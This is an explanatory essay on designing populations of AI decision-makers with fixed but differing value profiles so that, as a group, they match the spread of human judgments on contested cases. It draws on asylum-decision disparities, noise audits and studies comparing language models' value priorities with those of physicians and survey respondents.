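# Stable value profiles for AI decision-makers: keeping each one consistent and the population diverse

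## Why would anyone give AI decision-makers different but stable values?

Stable value profiles are a design for AI systems that make or advise on contested decisions. Each AI decision-maker gets a fixed set of priorities among competing values and applies it to every case. The designer picks the sets so that the AI decision-makers, as a group, split on a hard case in roughly the same proportions as human decision-makers would. An office with a hundred human officers has a hundred sets of priorities, but if it uses one language model for all its cases, every applicant is judged by the same set.

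The difficulty arises with forced-choice decisions, which require picking one of a few fixed options, such as approve or refuse. In a psychiatric emergency, a physician may have to choose between holding a patient involuntarily and discharging them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, presented this dilemma to a panel of physicians as one of 50 clinical cases, and the panel split sharply. On their reading, the hold serves the patient's interests and avoids foreseeable harm, but it violates the patient's autonomy and is in tension with justice. Medical ethics recognises all four values and deliberately leaves them unranked, so two competent physicians with the same chart can reach opposite answers without either being mistaken. More information may not help because, according to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026),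 people in such disputes differ partly about which facts matter and how.

### Value profiles

A value profile is the set of priorities among competing values that a decision-maker applies to every case it decides. Chandak and colleagues infer such profiles from choices. For each case they score how each option bears on each value: +1 if the option promotes the value, 0 if it is neutral, −1 if it violates the value. Subtracting the second option's score from the first option's gives a difference Δ for each value, and a decision-maker's weights w then predict the choice:

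log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that Δ for the involuntary hold is +1 for the patient's interests and for avoiding harm, and −1 for autonomy and for justice. A physician who gives these four values weights of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5, respectively, has log-odds of −0.5, or a 38 percent chance of choosing the hold. If the weight on autonomy drops from 2 to 1, the log-odds rise to +0.5 and the chance to 62 percent. A moderate change in one priority therefore reverses the more likely decision for the same patient.

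Weights of this kind describe a tendency, so choices can still vary when the same case comes up again. A decision-maker with a fully stable profile takes the higher-scoring side every time.

A profile can also be written in prose. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, then used it to predict the person's ratings on new questions. On the four large datasets they tested, the descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings. The descriptions also predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except on a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation already explained a lot. This is some evidence that a profile short enough to read can capture much of what makes one person's judgments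 differ from another's.

### Three kinds of pluralism

An AI system can reflect human disagreement in more than one way. *Position*, a research roadmap by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

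A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. On the streets question, the model would present the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. This works for advice but not for a decision to approve or refuse, because a one-word answer can't include opposing views.

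Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully follows a perspective someone gives it. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers the streets question coherently from that priority. Someone still has to decide which perspectives are acceptable.

Under distributional pluralism, if half of a chosen population would expand broadly, 30 percent would expand with exemptions and 20 percent would change nothing, the model gives those answers at those rates. The spread of human answers it is supposed to match is its target distribution. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the designer first screens out unreasonable answers. They also note that someone must choose the population, with no obvious candidate for a general-purpose model, and that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour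 needs tight control. A benefits office seems to need such control, which is a good reason to look for a way to match human frequencies without having each decision-maker answer at random.

Stable profiles apply steerability to each decision-maker separately, with the goal of distributional pluralism across the population. Most of the field instead tries to make a single AI better represent diverse views, as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) observes.

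Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give what is probably the closest formal treatment in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They replace the usual single reward function (a rule for scoring a model's responses, which developers train the model to maximise) with a small weighted set of them. Each function is internally consistent and is used to train its own version of the model. For any two responses, the weighted share of functions that score the first higher should equal the share of human annotators who prefer it. They prove that about 1/ε functions are enough to bring the average squared gap between those shares down to ε. An ε of 0.01, for instance, corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. They also prove that dropping the most eccentric functions reduces accuracy only slightly, so a designer can get the overall proportions roughly right without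 including extreme viewpoints.

Halpern and colleagues describe a "distributional" mode, in which the system picks one of the trained versions at random for each request. They recommend it mainly for creative work such as stories and images, where people don't mind getting a different answer next time. Applicants for a benefit would mind, so for those decisions the same versions could instead form a fixed population, with each one permanently assigned its own share of the cases.

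*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* suggests an objection to all of this. It treats pluralism as keeping disagreement visible in the exchange between a person and a system, and a spread of outputs does not do that. An applicant refused by one profile does not learn that other profiles would have approved the application. Matching a distribution does not seem to solve this problem, and an office that cared about it would have to tell applicants when their case was close.

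### Measuring the match

The usual yardstick for a match between two sets of proportions is total variation distance. For human proportions P and model proportions Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The result is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another to make the two sets of proportions equal. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answer in common.

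*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes a survey question on how much priority the American government should give to education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8 percent chose "a top priority", 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said it should not be done at all. A model that always gives the most popular answer is farther from this distribution of answers (a distance of 0.46) than a model that picks among the four options uniformly at random (0.38).

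The same thing happens on a larger scale. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) averaged the distance from people's actual answers over three collections of opinion questions. The average was about 0.71 for always giving the majority answer and 0.36 for spreading answers evenly across the options, so always giving the most common answer resembled the group less.

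A small distance between a model's distribution of answers and a human group's can hide important differences. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that divides 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers, and a model that divides 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of the group holds. They also construct two equally large groups, one favouring an option by 80 percent and the other by 20, and a model that gives each group's answers in place of the other's. The overall distance is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.6. So a claim that a model matches "the human distribution" means little unless it specifies which humans.

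### One application in a hundred copies

In an invented example, a person who clearly needs a benefit applies for it but sends in a required document late, with an excuse that an officer could reasonably accept or reject. Of 100 human officers, 60 would approve the application because they put need first, and 40 would refuse it because they put equal enforcement of the deadline first. Now 100 people submit this application, identical in every respect the rules allow an officer to consider.

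Suppose first that one uniform model decides every copy. Chandak and colleagues found that current models tend to give the same answer each time on such cases. If the model leans towards approval, all 100 applicants therefore get the benefit, and the distance from the human split is 0.4. If it leans towards refusal, none of them get it, and the distance is 0.6.

Fresh sampling means drawing a new answer at random each time a case comes in, here with a 60 percent chance of approval. About 60 copies succeed, though the number will usually vary between 50 and 70. This matches the human officers only as long as nobody retries, and a refused applicant can send the form again. If all 40 do so once, about 24 of them succeed, which brings approvals to about 84. After another round the figure is about 94.

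Fresh sampling also needs a reliable source of randomness, and language models have been a bad one. Meister and colleagues told models how a coin was biased and found that the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were far off, even though the models could state the bias correctly. On opinion questions, the percentages GPT-4 wrote out were within 0.23 of the human distribution, but its next-word probabilities were 0.55 away. These tests date from 2024, and newer models may do better. In any case, the problem is easy to fix, because the model can state the percentages and an ordinary random number generator can make the draw.

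With stable profiles, the office runs 100 instances, each a running copy of a model with its own instructions and memory. Sixty have a profile that puts need first, and 40 have one that puts the deadline first. Each instance receives one of the 100 identical applications, so 60 applicants succeed. An applicant who resubmits to the same instance gets the same answer. The 60–40 split holds only across the whole population, though, and depends on how the office distributes the applications. If one instance received all 100, it would approve all of them or none.

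If the designer draws the 100 profiles at random from a larger pool instead of setting the mix by hand, the office might end up with 65 instances that put need first. Such chance deviations would even out over many cases if values were sampled afresh for each one. With stable profiles, a deviation at set-up affects every later case of this kind.

Finally, the office can combine several profiles into an ensemble that decides by majority vote. A panel large enough to mirror the population will almost always have a majority for approval, so nearly 100 copies succeed. The minority's priorities are represented in every vote but almost never affect the outcome.

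| System | Copies approved | Distance from the human split | Effect of resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform model | 100 | 0.4 | Same answer |
| Fresh sampling | About 60 | Near 0 | Answer may change |
| 100 instances with fixed profiles | About 60 | Near 0 | Same answer from the same instance |
| Majority vote of profiles | Close to 100 | Close to 0.4 | Almost always the same answer |

### Variation within and between decision-makers

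In this example, the aim of matching the human spread is in tension with the aim of treating like cases alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the second aim to Aristotle and applies it to judges, who should usually reach the same answer on identical cases. Real courts share this aim. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* points out that they instruct jurors to apply the law and set aside their own preferences, so that any competent jury would return the same verdict.

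When applications are identical, no design can fully achieve both equal treatment and a match with the human officers' 60–40 split. Equal treatment means approving all 100 applications or none, which puts the distance from the human officers at 0.4 or more. With a 60–40 split, the two applicants get different answers in 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs, whether the split comes from random draws or from fixed profiles.

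What fixed profiles change is where the variation sits. Let pᵢ be the chance that decision-maker i approves this application, and p the average of those chances over all decision-makers. If every decision-maker handles the same number of copies, the variance of the answers splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right is variation within decision-makers, or how unpredictable each one is when the same case comes back. The second is variation between them. With p = 0.6, the total is 0.24. Under fresh sampling, every pᵢ is 0.6, so all of the variation is within decision-makers. Under fixed profiles, sixty of the pᵢ are 1 and forty are 0, so the total is still 0.24, but all of it is between decision-makers. A uniform model reduces the total to zero, and a large vote reduces it nearly to zero, but both give up the match.

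Whether the variation lies within decision-makers or between them matters to the people affected. An instance that varies from one decision to the next has no policy on late documents. If the variation is only between instances, each one has a policy that an auditor can look up and that carries over to other cases. Suppose a second application raises the same clash between need and deadlines, again with 60 percent of officers in favour. Under fixed profiles, the same 60 instances approve both applications. With independent random draws, only 36 percent of decision-makers would approve both, and nearly half would approve one and refuse the other for no reason. Even under fixed profiles, the applicant still depends on luck, because the outcome depends on which instance receives the application.

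Human officers are presumably somewhere in the middle. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models one person as holding several priorities at once. A given decision can activate only some of these priorities or bring them into conflict, and such a person might well answer differently on another day. If half the officers approved with an 80 percent chance and the other half with a 40 percent chance, the average would again be 60 percent, but the variance would be 0.20 within officers and only 0.04 between them. A survey that asks each officer once cannot distinguish this office from one with 60 firm approvers and 40 firm refusers. Halpern and colleagues describe a related limit: without the annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same percentages. Measuring how steady the human officers are would require giving the same officers the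 same case twice.

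## How much do human decision-makers differ, and which differences are worth keeping?

Asylum decisions in the United States come fairly close to showing how much human decision-makers would differ on the same case. Courts don't give one case to every judge, but asylum offices and immigration courts decide thousands of cases and assign most of them without regard to merit. Over enough cases, two judges in the same courthouse should see a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so a large gap between their approval rates must come mostly from the judges.

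### Asylum officers and judges

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 US asylum officers and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Officers interview people who apply on their own initiative, and judges hear the claims that officers refer to court. To keep the cases comparable, the study compared judges in the same court on applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombians and another to 88 percent. New York judges ranged from 5 to 96 percent for Albanians, and San Francisco judges from 3 to 84 percent for Indians. If the two Miami judges saw equivalent applicants, they would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 Colombians.

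Chance differences in the cases officers receive can't explain gaps this large. One asylum officer decided 273 claims from Chinese applicants and granted none, while the office as a whole granted 15 percent of such claims. At that rate, the officer would have granted about 41.

The count of outliers is less reliable than the ranges. An adjudicator counts as an outlier if their grant rate is more than 50 percent above or below the local mean. In the office with the 15 percent mean, anyone above 22.5 percent qualifies, and 31 of 52 officers were outliers. Another office granted 72 percent of Ethiopian claims and had no outliers, but an officer there would have needed a grant rate above 108 percent to be one on the high side.

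Later data also show large differences between judges. In *Asylum* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adjusted statistically for features such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependents. The estimated chance of success for the same representative applicant still varied between judges by 47 percentage points for claims that began with an application to the government, and by 57 points for claims first raised before a judge. GAO had no data on the merits of individual claims, so some of that variation may come from the cases. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from the nonpartisan data project TRAC, gives ranges of 4.8 to 97.1 percent among San Francisco judges and 2.6 to 92.4 percent among New York City judges over six years. TRAC includes only judges with at least 100 decisions. It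 argues in *Asylum Decisions Vary Widely Across Judges and Courts* that this should be enough, with random assignment, to give judges on the same court an equivalent mix of cases.

### Noise audits

A range measures the gap between the two most extreme people in a building. An organisation can estimate the gap between two typical colleagues by giving many of them the same case and comparing their answers. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this exercise a noise audit and the unwanted variation it measures "noise".

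Their best-known audit took place at a large insurance company, with Insurance Thought Leadership giving the number of underwriters as 48. The underwriters read realistic files of a kind they handled every day, such as a financial firm seeking cover against fraud, and each set a premium in dollars. As Kahneman explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the measure takes two underwriters at random and divides the difference between their premiums by the average of the two:

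relative difference = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2)

Executives expected premiums to differ by about 10 percent, for example $9,500 and $10,500. The median difference was 55 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, which corresponds to premiums of $7,250 and $12,750. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43 percent.

Criminal sentencing shows similar gaps. In a summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Econlib describes a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended sentences for the same burglary case, ranging from 30 days to five years in prison.

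The insurance figures are weaker evidence about values than the sentencing figures, because a premium is largely a forecast of what the insurer will have to pay. When two underwriters quote premiums 55 percent apart, at least one of them has misjudged the risk, and the difference probably doesn't come from how they weigh competing values.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, such as when some judges are stricter overall. Pattern noise is the difference in how people react to particular features of a case, such as a vulnerable victim or a repeat offender. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same case from day to day.

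Suppose three judges each sentence the same three offenders. The invented figures below are the average sentences, in years, that each judge would give each offender over many different days.

| | Theft from a frail victim | Third burglary | Stabbing in a fight | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge B | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Judge C | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Case average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

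The last column shows the level noise. Judge A is one year stricter than the overall average of six years, and Judge C is one year more lenient. If the judges differed only in level, A would add a year to every case average and give 5, 7 and 9 years. A actually gives 7, 5 and 9 years, and the differences, two years more for the theft and two years less for the burglary, are the pattern noise.

The average squared level deviation is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and the average squared leftover over the nine cells is 24/9, or about 2.67. Their sum is 10/3, or about 3.33, which equals the average variance among the three sentences for the same offender. Pattern noise is four times as large as level noise here. Someone who saw only the judges' averages would think the judges fairly similar, yet the thief gets seven years from A and two from B. Sibony and Sunstein report that pattern noise is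 in many cases the largest of the three kinds of noise.

If each judge's sentence on a given day is also equally likely to be one year above or one year below the figure in the table, occasion noise adds 1 and the total becomes 4.33. In the previous section's terms, occasion noise is variation within decision-makers, while level and pattern noise are variation between them.

Grant rates mostly capture level noise. Two judges who each grant half of their cases could disagree about every applicant. Breaking the rates down by nationality reveals some of the disagreement that overall rates hide. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found one asylum office where only one officer in eleven was an outlier across all the countries they studied combined, yet officers' grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3 to 88 percent. They suggest that the officers may have disagreed about the extent of persecution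 in India or of fraud among Indian applicants.

Value profiles mainly produce pattern differences, because two profiles diverge most on cases where the values conflict. Pure level noise would add a constant to an officer's log-odds of approval, whatever the case involves. The two are easy to confuse. If every case in an office sets need against deadlines, an officer who cares more about need will approve more often and look generally lenient.

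### Which differences could be legitimate?

An AI population has no reason to imitate occasion noise. Kahneman told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that sentences can vary with the outside temperature, with defendants faring worse on hot days. Nobody thinks the weather should affect a sentence. This is another argument against fresh sampling, because all the variation it produces is occasion noise.

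Kahneman would remove level and pattern noise as well. In the same interview he holds that judges should be interchangeable and give identical sentences in identical cases. He made the general case to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: an organisation that makes judgments wants to speak with one voice, and noise does as much damage to accuracy as bias does. In symbols,

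mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A noise audit can measure variation without knowing the correct answer, but that variation is error, in the equation's sense, only if a correct answer exists. A diagnosis has a correct answer, and a premium largely does too. When competent people can rank the competing values differently, as the physicians did on involuntary commitment, the equation doesn't establish that either side is mistaken. Kahneman's appeal to equal treatment still applies in such cases because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

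Defining noise as unwanted variation leaves some room for disagreement. Sibony stresses to Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that the word "unwanted" matters, because variation is sometimes harmless or even desirable. Kahneman gives the example of film reviewers, whom nobody wants to be identical. Kahneman also concedes to Nesterak that judges disagree with him and treat their individual sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument.

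Legal scholars have also defended a tolerant view of asylum disparities. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes a reply to *Refugee Roulette* in which the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky cautioned against drastic responses and argued that we have to live with some inconsistency. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues are much more troubled by the disparities, but they also reject quotas for grant rates, partly because the mean grant rate isn't self-evidently the right one.

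An agency may tolerate disparities among its staff because the available remedies, such as quotas or political control of judges, are worse. That is not a reason to build the same disparities into an AI system, because a designer who can set the system's behaviour directly doesn't face quite the same trade-off. To justify reproducing a human difference, the designer needs some evidence that it comes from a reasonable disagreement about values.

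### Telling values from error

Asylum decisions show why this is difficult, because a grant rate combines several sources of disagreement. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues explain that an adjudicator decides both whether the applicant is telling the truth and whether the story, if true, meets the legal definition of a refugee. The first question has a right answer, even if nobody can be certain of it. The second leaves some room for judgment, but they expect experienced adjudicators to vary relatively little on it. They also mention differences in political philosophy as a possible cause of the disparities.

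One kind of evidence is the reason a person gives. "The rules don't allow late documents" is a claim about the rules that someone can look up, while "everyone should face the same deadline" is a priority. People don't always know or admit their real reasons, so a stated priority should also predict the person's decisions in other cases with the same conflict. Some influences will never appear in a written decision. In the data of Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, female immigration judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and male judges 37.3 percent. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted fewer claims the longer they had served there. Neither correlation shows whether the cause is a value, a prejudice or relevant experience. Among asylum officers, men granted slightly more claims than women, 44 percent compared with 41.

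Another test is whether a difference is stable over time. A person who reverses their answer when the same case returns, with nothing relevant changed, was probably not expressing a settled priority. Court records allow only a rough version of this test. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) covers 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. TRAC notes that a judge's mix of cases and current immigration policy also affect these rates, so the judges' values may not have changed at all. A grant rate from one year is therefore a poor measure of a lasting profile. Even a stable difference may not be worth keeping, because prejudices can be stable too.

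The most informative test is probably whether decision-makers still disagree when they all have full information. For the Indian asylum cases, an agency could give all its officers the same evidence on conditions in India and on known frauds, then ask them to decide the same files again. Any disagreement that disappears was about facts. The officers should write down their second answers separately, because deference to a boss could easily be mistaken for agreement. Sibony pointed out to Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that when the boss speaks first, everyone else drifts towards the boss's answer.

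Even this test can't fully separate differences in values from other differences, since people with different values also differ about which facts matter. A sincere, stable and well-informed officer may still count it against applicants that they come from a certain country. To exclude that officer's refusals, someone has to decide which reasons are acceptable, and measuring disagreement can't settle that.

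### What the target distribution should include

The raw human distribution is therefore a bad target for an AI population. It contains occasion noise, factual mistakes and prejudice, and it depends on who holds the job. TRAC counts 279 immigration judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38 percent of the bench at the end of 2024. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the administration removed judges with high grant rates. Judges granted asylum in 5.5 percent of cases in June 2026, compared with more than 50 percent earlier in the Biden presidency. Matching an AI population to the June figures would partly copy that year's appointments policy.

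Screening should depend on the reasons behind answers, keeping rare answers that have an acceptable reason and removing even common answers that rest on a mistake. Halpern and colleagues showed that dropping the most eccentric reward functions reduces accuracy only slightly, but they measured accuracy as agreement with the annotators as they are. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that an unusually generous judge may be deciding fairly while a group of strict colleagues lowers the average.

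In the example of the late document, 60 of 100 officers approve and 40 refuse. Suppose interviewers find that four of the approvers never noticed the document was late. Of those who refused, eight wrongly believed that the rules forbid any exception, and four distrusted the applicant's nationality. Excluding these 16 officers leaves 56 approvals and 28 refusals, so the target becomes 67 percent approval instead of 60. This assumes that the 16 would otherwise have divided like the rest, so it would be better to correct the 12 who made factual mistakes and ask them again.

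If the document had arrived on time and the applicant plainly qualified, some of the hundred officers might still refuse out of haste or hostility. But no reasonable officer could refuse, so every profile in the AI population should approve.

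## Do today's AI models already differ enough?

An office might not need to assign value profiles if the AI models on the market already weigh values differently. Hospitals would license models from different companies, so patients across the country would get a range of judgments without anyone having to design it. This works only if the models differ on contested cases and those differences reach the people affected.

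### Twelve models and twenty-five physicians

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave VALUEPRISM, their test of 50 clinical dilemmas, to 12 models from 12 companies. Each model answered every case ten times, at a setting that lets answers vary between attempts. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once.

Entropy measures how divided a set of answers is. If a share p of the answers favours one option,

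H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 1 for an even split. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, the value for a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so each of them gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases.

The models' answers generally didn't vary more on the cases that divide physicians, so variation in a model's answers isn't a sign that a case is contested. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 across the 12 models and was at most 0.29.

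This consistency doesn't seem to depend on the wording of the cases. In a test with three models, rewording the sentences that express the values changed fewer than 9 percent of answers on average, compared with 3 percent for resubmitting the same text. Reversing the values, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23 percent. A single model therefore already behaves much like a decision-maker with a fixed value profile.

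### How far apart are the models' priorities?

To compare priorities, Chandak and colleagues fit the logistic model described earlier to each decision-maker's choices, looking for the four weights that make those choices most probable. A physician who keeps choosing the option that respects autonomy, whatever it costs in other values, ends up with a large weight on autonomy. They then turn the weights into shares that add up to 1:

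share of value v = exp(wᵥ / 0.262) / sum of exp(w / 0.262) over all four values

The constant 0.262 comes from a simulation of 500 decision-makers with known priorities, where it recovered those priorities most accurately. With this constant, hypothetical weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become shares of 45, 31, 14 and 10 percent.

Some of the resulting profiles, in percent, are:

| | Autonomy | Patient's interests | Avoiding harm | Justice |
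|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

These estimates are rough. When physicians relabelled which values each option promotes or violates, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top priority. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was more stable.

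The distance between two profiles P and Q is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is now the entropy of the four shares. The divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no value in common. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 0.23 apart, based on the figures in the table. The average divergence over all pairs was 0.0998 among the models and 0.1135 among the physicians, and the difference was not statistically significant.

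The difference in diversity between the models and the physicians was not statistically significant, which means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero. They don't rule out large differences either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the models' diversity minus the physicians' runs from −0.064 to 0.040. At the lower end, the models would have less than half of the physicians' diversity, and at the upper end about a third more. To establish equality, researchers would have to choose in advance a difference too small to matter, such as 0.01 in either direction, and then show that the whole interval lies within that range. That would probably take far more than 12 models. Chandak and colleagues say that their result does not establish equivalence, and conclude only that they found no evidence of a monoculture in the models' values.

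Two groups can also be equally diverse but centre on different priorities. None of the 12 models gives autonomy more than about 31 percent of the weight, but 17 of the 25 physicians do, and eight physicians give it more than half. Four models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, are farther from the pooled physician profile than 95 percent of individual physicians are, and all four put little weight on autonomy. Patients spread evenly across the 12 models would meet a wide range of priorities, but no model would advise them the way the physicians who most value autonomy would. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through academic medical centres, so physicians elsewhere may care less about autonomy.

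### One patient meets one model

Even if the market offered a perfectly diverse set of models, a patient would get advice only from the one their hospital or phone uses. Chandak and colleagues call the result a deployment monoculture, in which everyone who depends on the same model gets advice based on the same value profile. Patients of human doctors can change doctors or ask for a second opinion, and their care team may debate the case. The researchers see no equivalent safeguards for models that advise patients directly.

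The recommendations patients receive also depend on each model's market share. Suppose 7 of 12 models would recommend the involuntary hold and 5 would recommend discharge, close to a 58–42 split among physicians. If the three most popular models serve 80 percent of patients and all three recommend the hold, at least 80 percent of patients get that recommendation. Companies win customers through price, speed and general ability, so there is little reason to expect the models, weighted by market share, to match the human distribution of values.

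Nobody holds the mix steady, either. When Chandak and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, its weight on autonomy was 12 percent, about twice that of GPT-5.2. The two models' usual recommendations differed on 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital that switched to the newer version would have reversed its advice on those cases for all its patients at once, perhaps without noticing.

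### Evidence that models agree with one another

Other studies find much less variety between models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one of them, the user works in an office that dislikes conflict and wonders whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies about the user's work or let it go. Ten people judged each dilemma, and each model answered it 20 times.

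The study measures agreement as the share of answers on the more popular side, so it runs from 50 to 100 percent. On questions that split people evenly, agreement among a single model's own answers averaged more than 91 percent, which fits the medical results. The researchers then took one answer from each of ten models from different families, and agreement never fell below 83 percent, however divided people were. They conclude that users are unlikely to find a different perspective by switching assistants.

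The contrast between 83 and 50 percent is a little exaggerated. In ten fair coin flips, the more common side comes up 62 percent of the time on average, so ten independent answers to an evenly balanced question usually wouldn't split five to five. A dilemma that split ten people five to five might also look less balanced with ten new people. Still, 83 percent seems too high for chance to explain.

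The instructions made the models pick one side in at most two sentences, because most models often hedged otherwise. The result is therefore more relevant to forced-choice decisions than to ordinary conversation. The human judges came mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Taubenfeld and colleagues present the comparison as a diagnosis and don't claim that an assistant should copy the human split.

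*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) finds even stronger agreement on questions with no stakes. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the models' answers to that prompt, whereas 31 percent of people in an earlier study named it first. In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the total, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison. Parikh also gave each model one vote per category, so that repeated answers from the same model couldn't inflate the agreement. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' answers were then about as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

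The human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, so the comparison is loose. Models also don't converge on everything. When asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. Of all 96 categories, "virtue" had the least dominant top answer, "honesty", which made up only 23 percent of answers.

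Even models that avoided the usual answer often agreed on the alternative. When models named a condiment other than "ketchup", 91 percent of their answers were "mustard". When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers. Telling models to be different may therefore only produce a new consensus, so a value profile has to specify how each instance should differ.

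Differences between models are also useful here only if they last. Parikh found that Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, when the usual answer was cheddar. WizardLM-2 gave many unusual answers, but most of them disappeared when the test always took the most probable word, so its originality was mostly variation between runs of the same model.

Training may explain part of the agreement. Parikh tested copies of several openly published models saved after each training stage. The models moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good responses. In one of these models, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23 to 54 percent at this stage and changed little afterwards. The untuned model already ranked the common answer above the main alternatives in 68 percent of categories.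 If companies start from similar text and use similar training methods, having more companies may add little variety.

### Why the findings differ

The raw answers in the medical study show that the findings of these studies differ less than they seem to. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60 to 92 percent of cases, compared with 38 to 82 percent for pairs of physicians, so by this measure the models agreed with one another more than the physicians did. If 83 percent of models take the same side of a dilemma, as in the lowest result of Taubenfeld and colleagues, two models picked at random agree about 72 percent of the time, which is well within the models' range for the medical cases.

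Models can have different priorities and still make the same decisions. In the involuntary hold case, the patient's interests and avoiding harm favour the hold, while autonomy and justice favour discharge. Suppose that one model gives the patient's interests a weight of 2 and every other value 0.5, and another model gives avoiding harm a weight of 2 and every other value 0.5. Their top priorities differ, but both have log-odds of

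2 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5

and an 82 percent chance of choosing the hold. They would part ways only on a case that sets the patient's interests against avoiding harm. For someone who wants to understand the models, the profiles are more informative. For the applicants in a benefits office, the decisions matter more, and on decisions the evidence points towards too little variety.

The difference between inferred values and raw answers can't explain everything, though. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also inferred values in *Do LLMs Have Values?* and still found the models bunched together. They asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the results with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, along ten dimensions such as tradition, power and self-direction. The models formed a compact group at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were farther from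 the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. The same set of models can look more diverse when the human comparison group is narrower. The comparison group here represented a large part of humanity, whereas the medical study used 25 American physicians with similar training.

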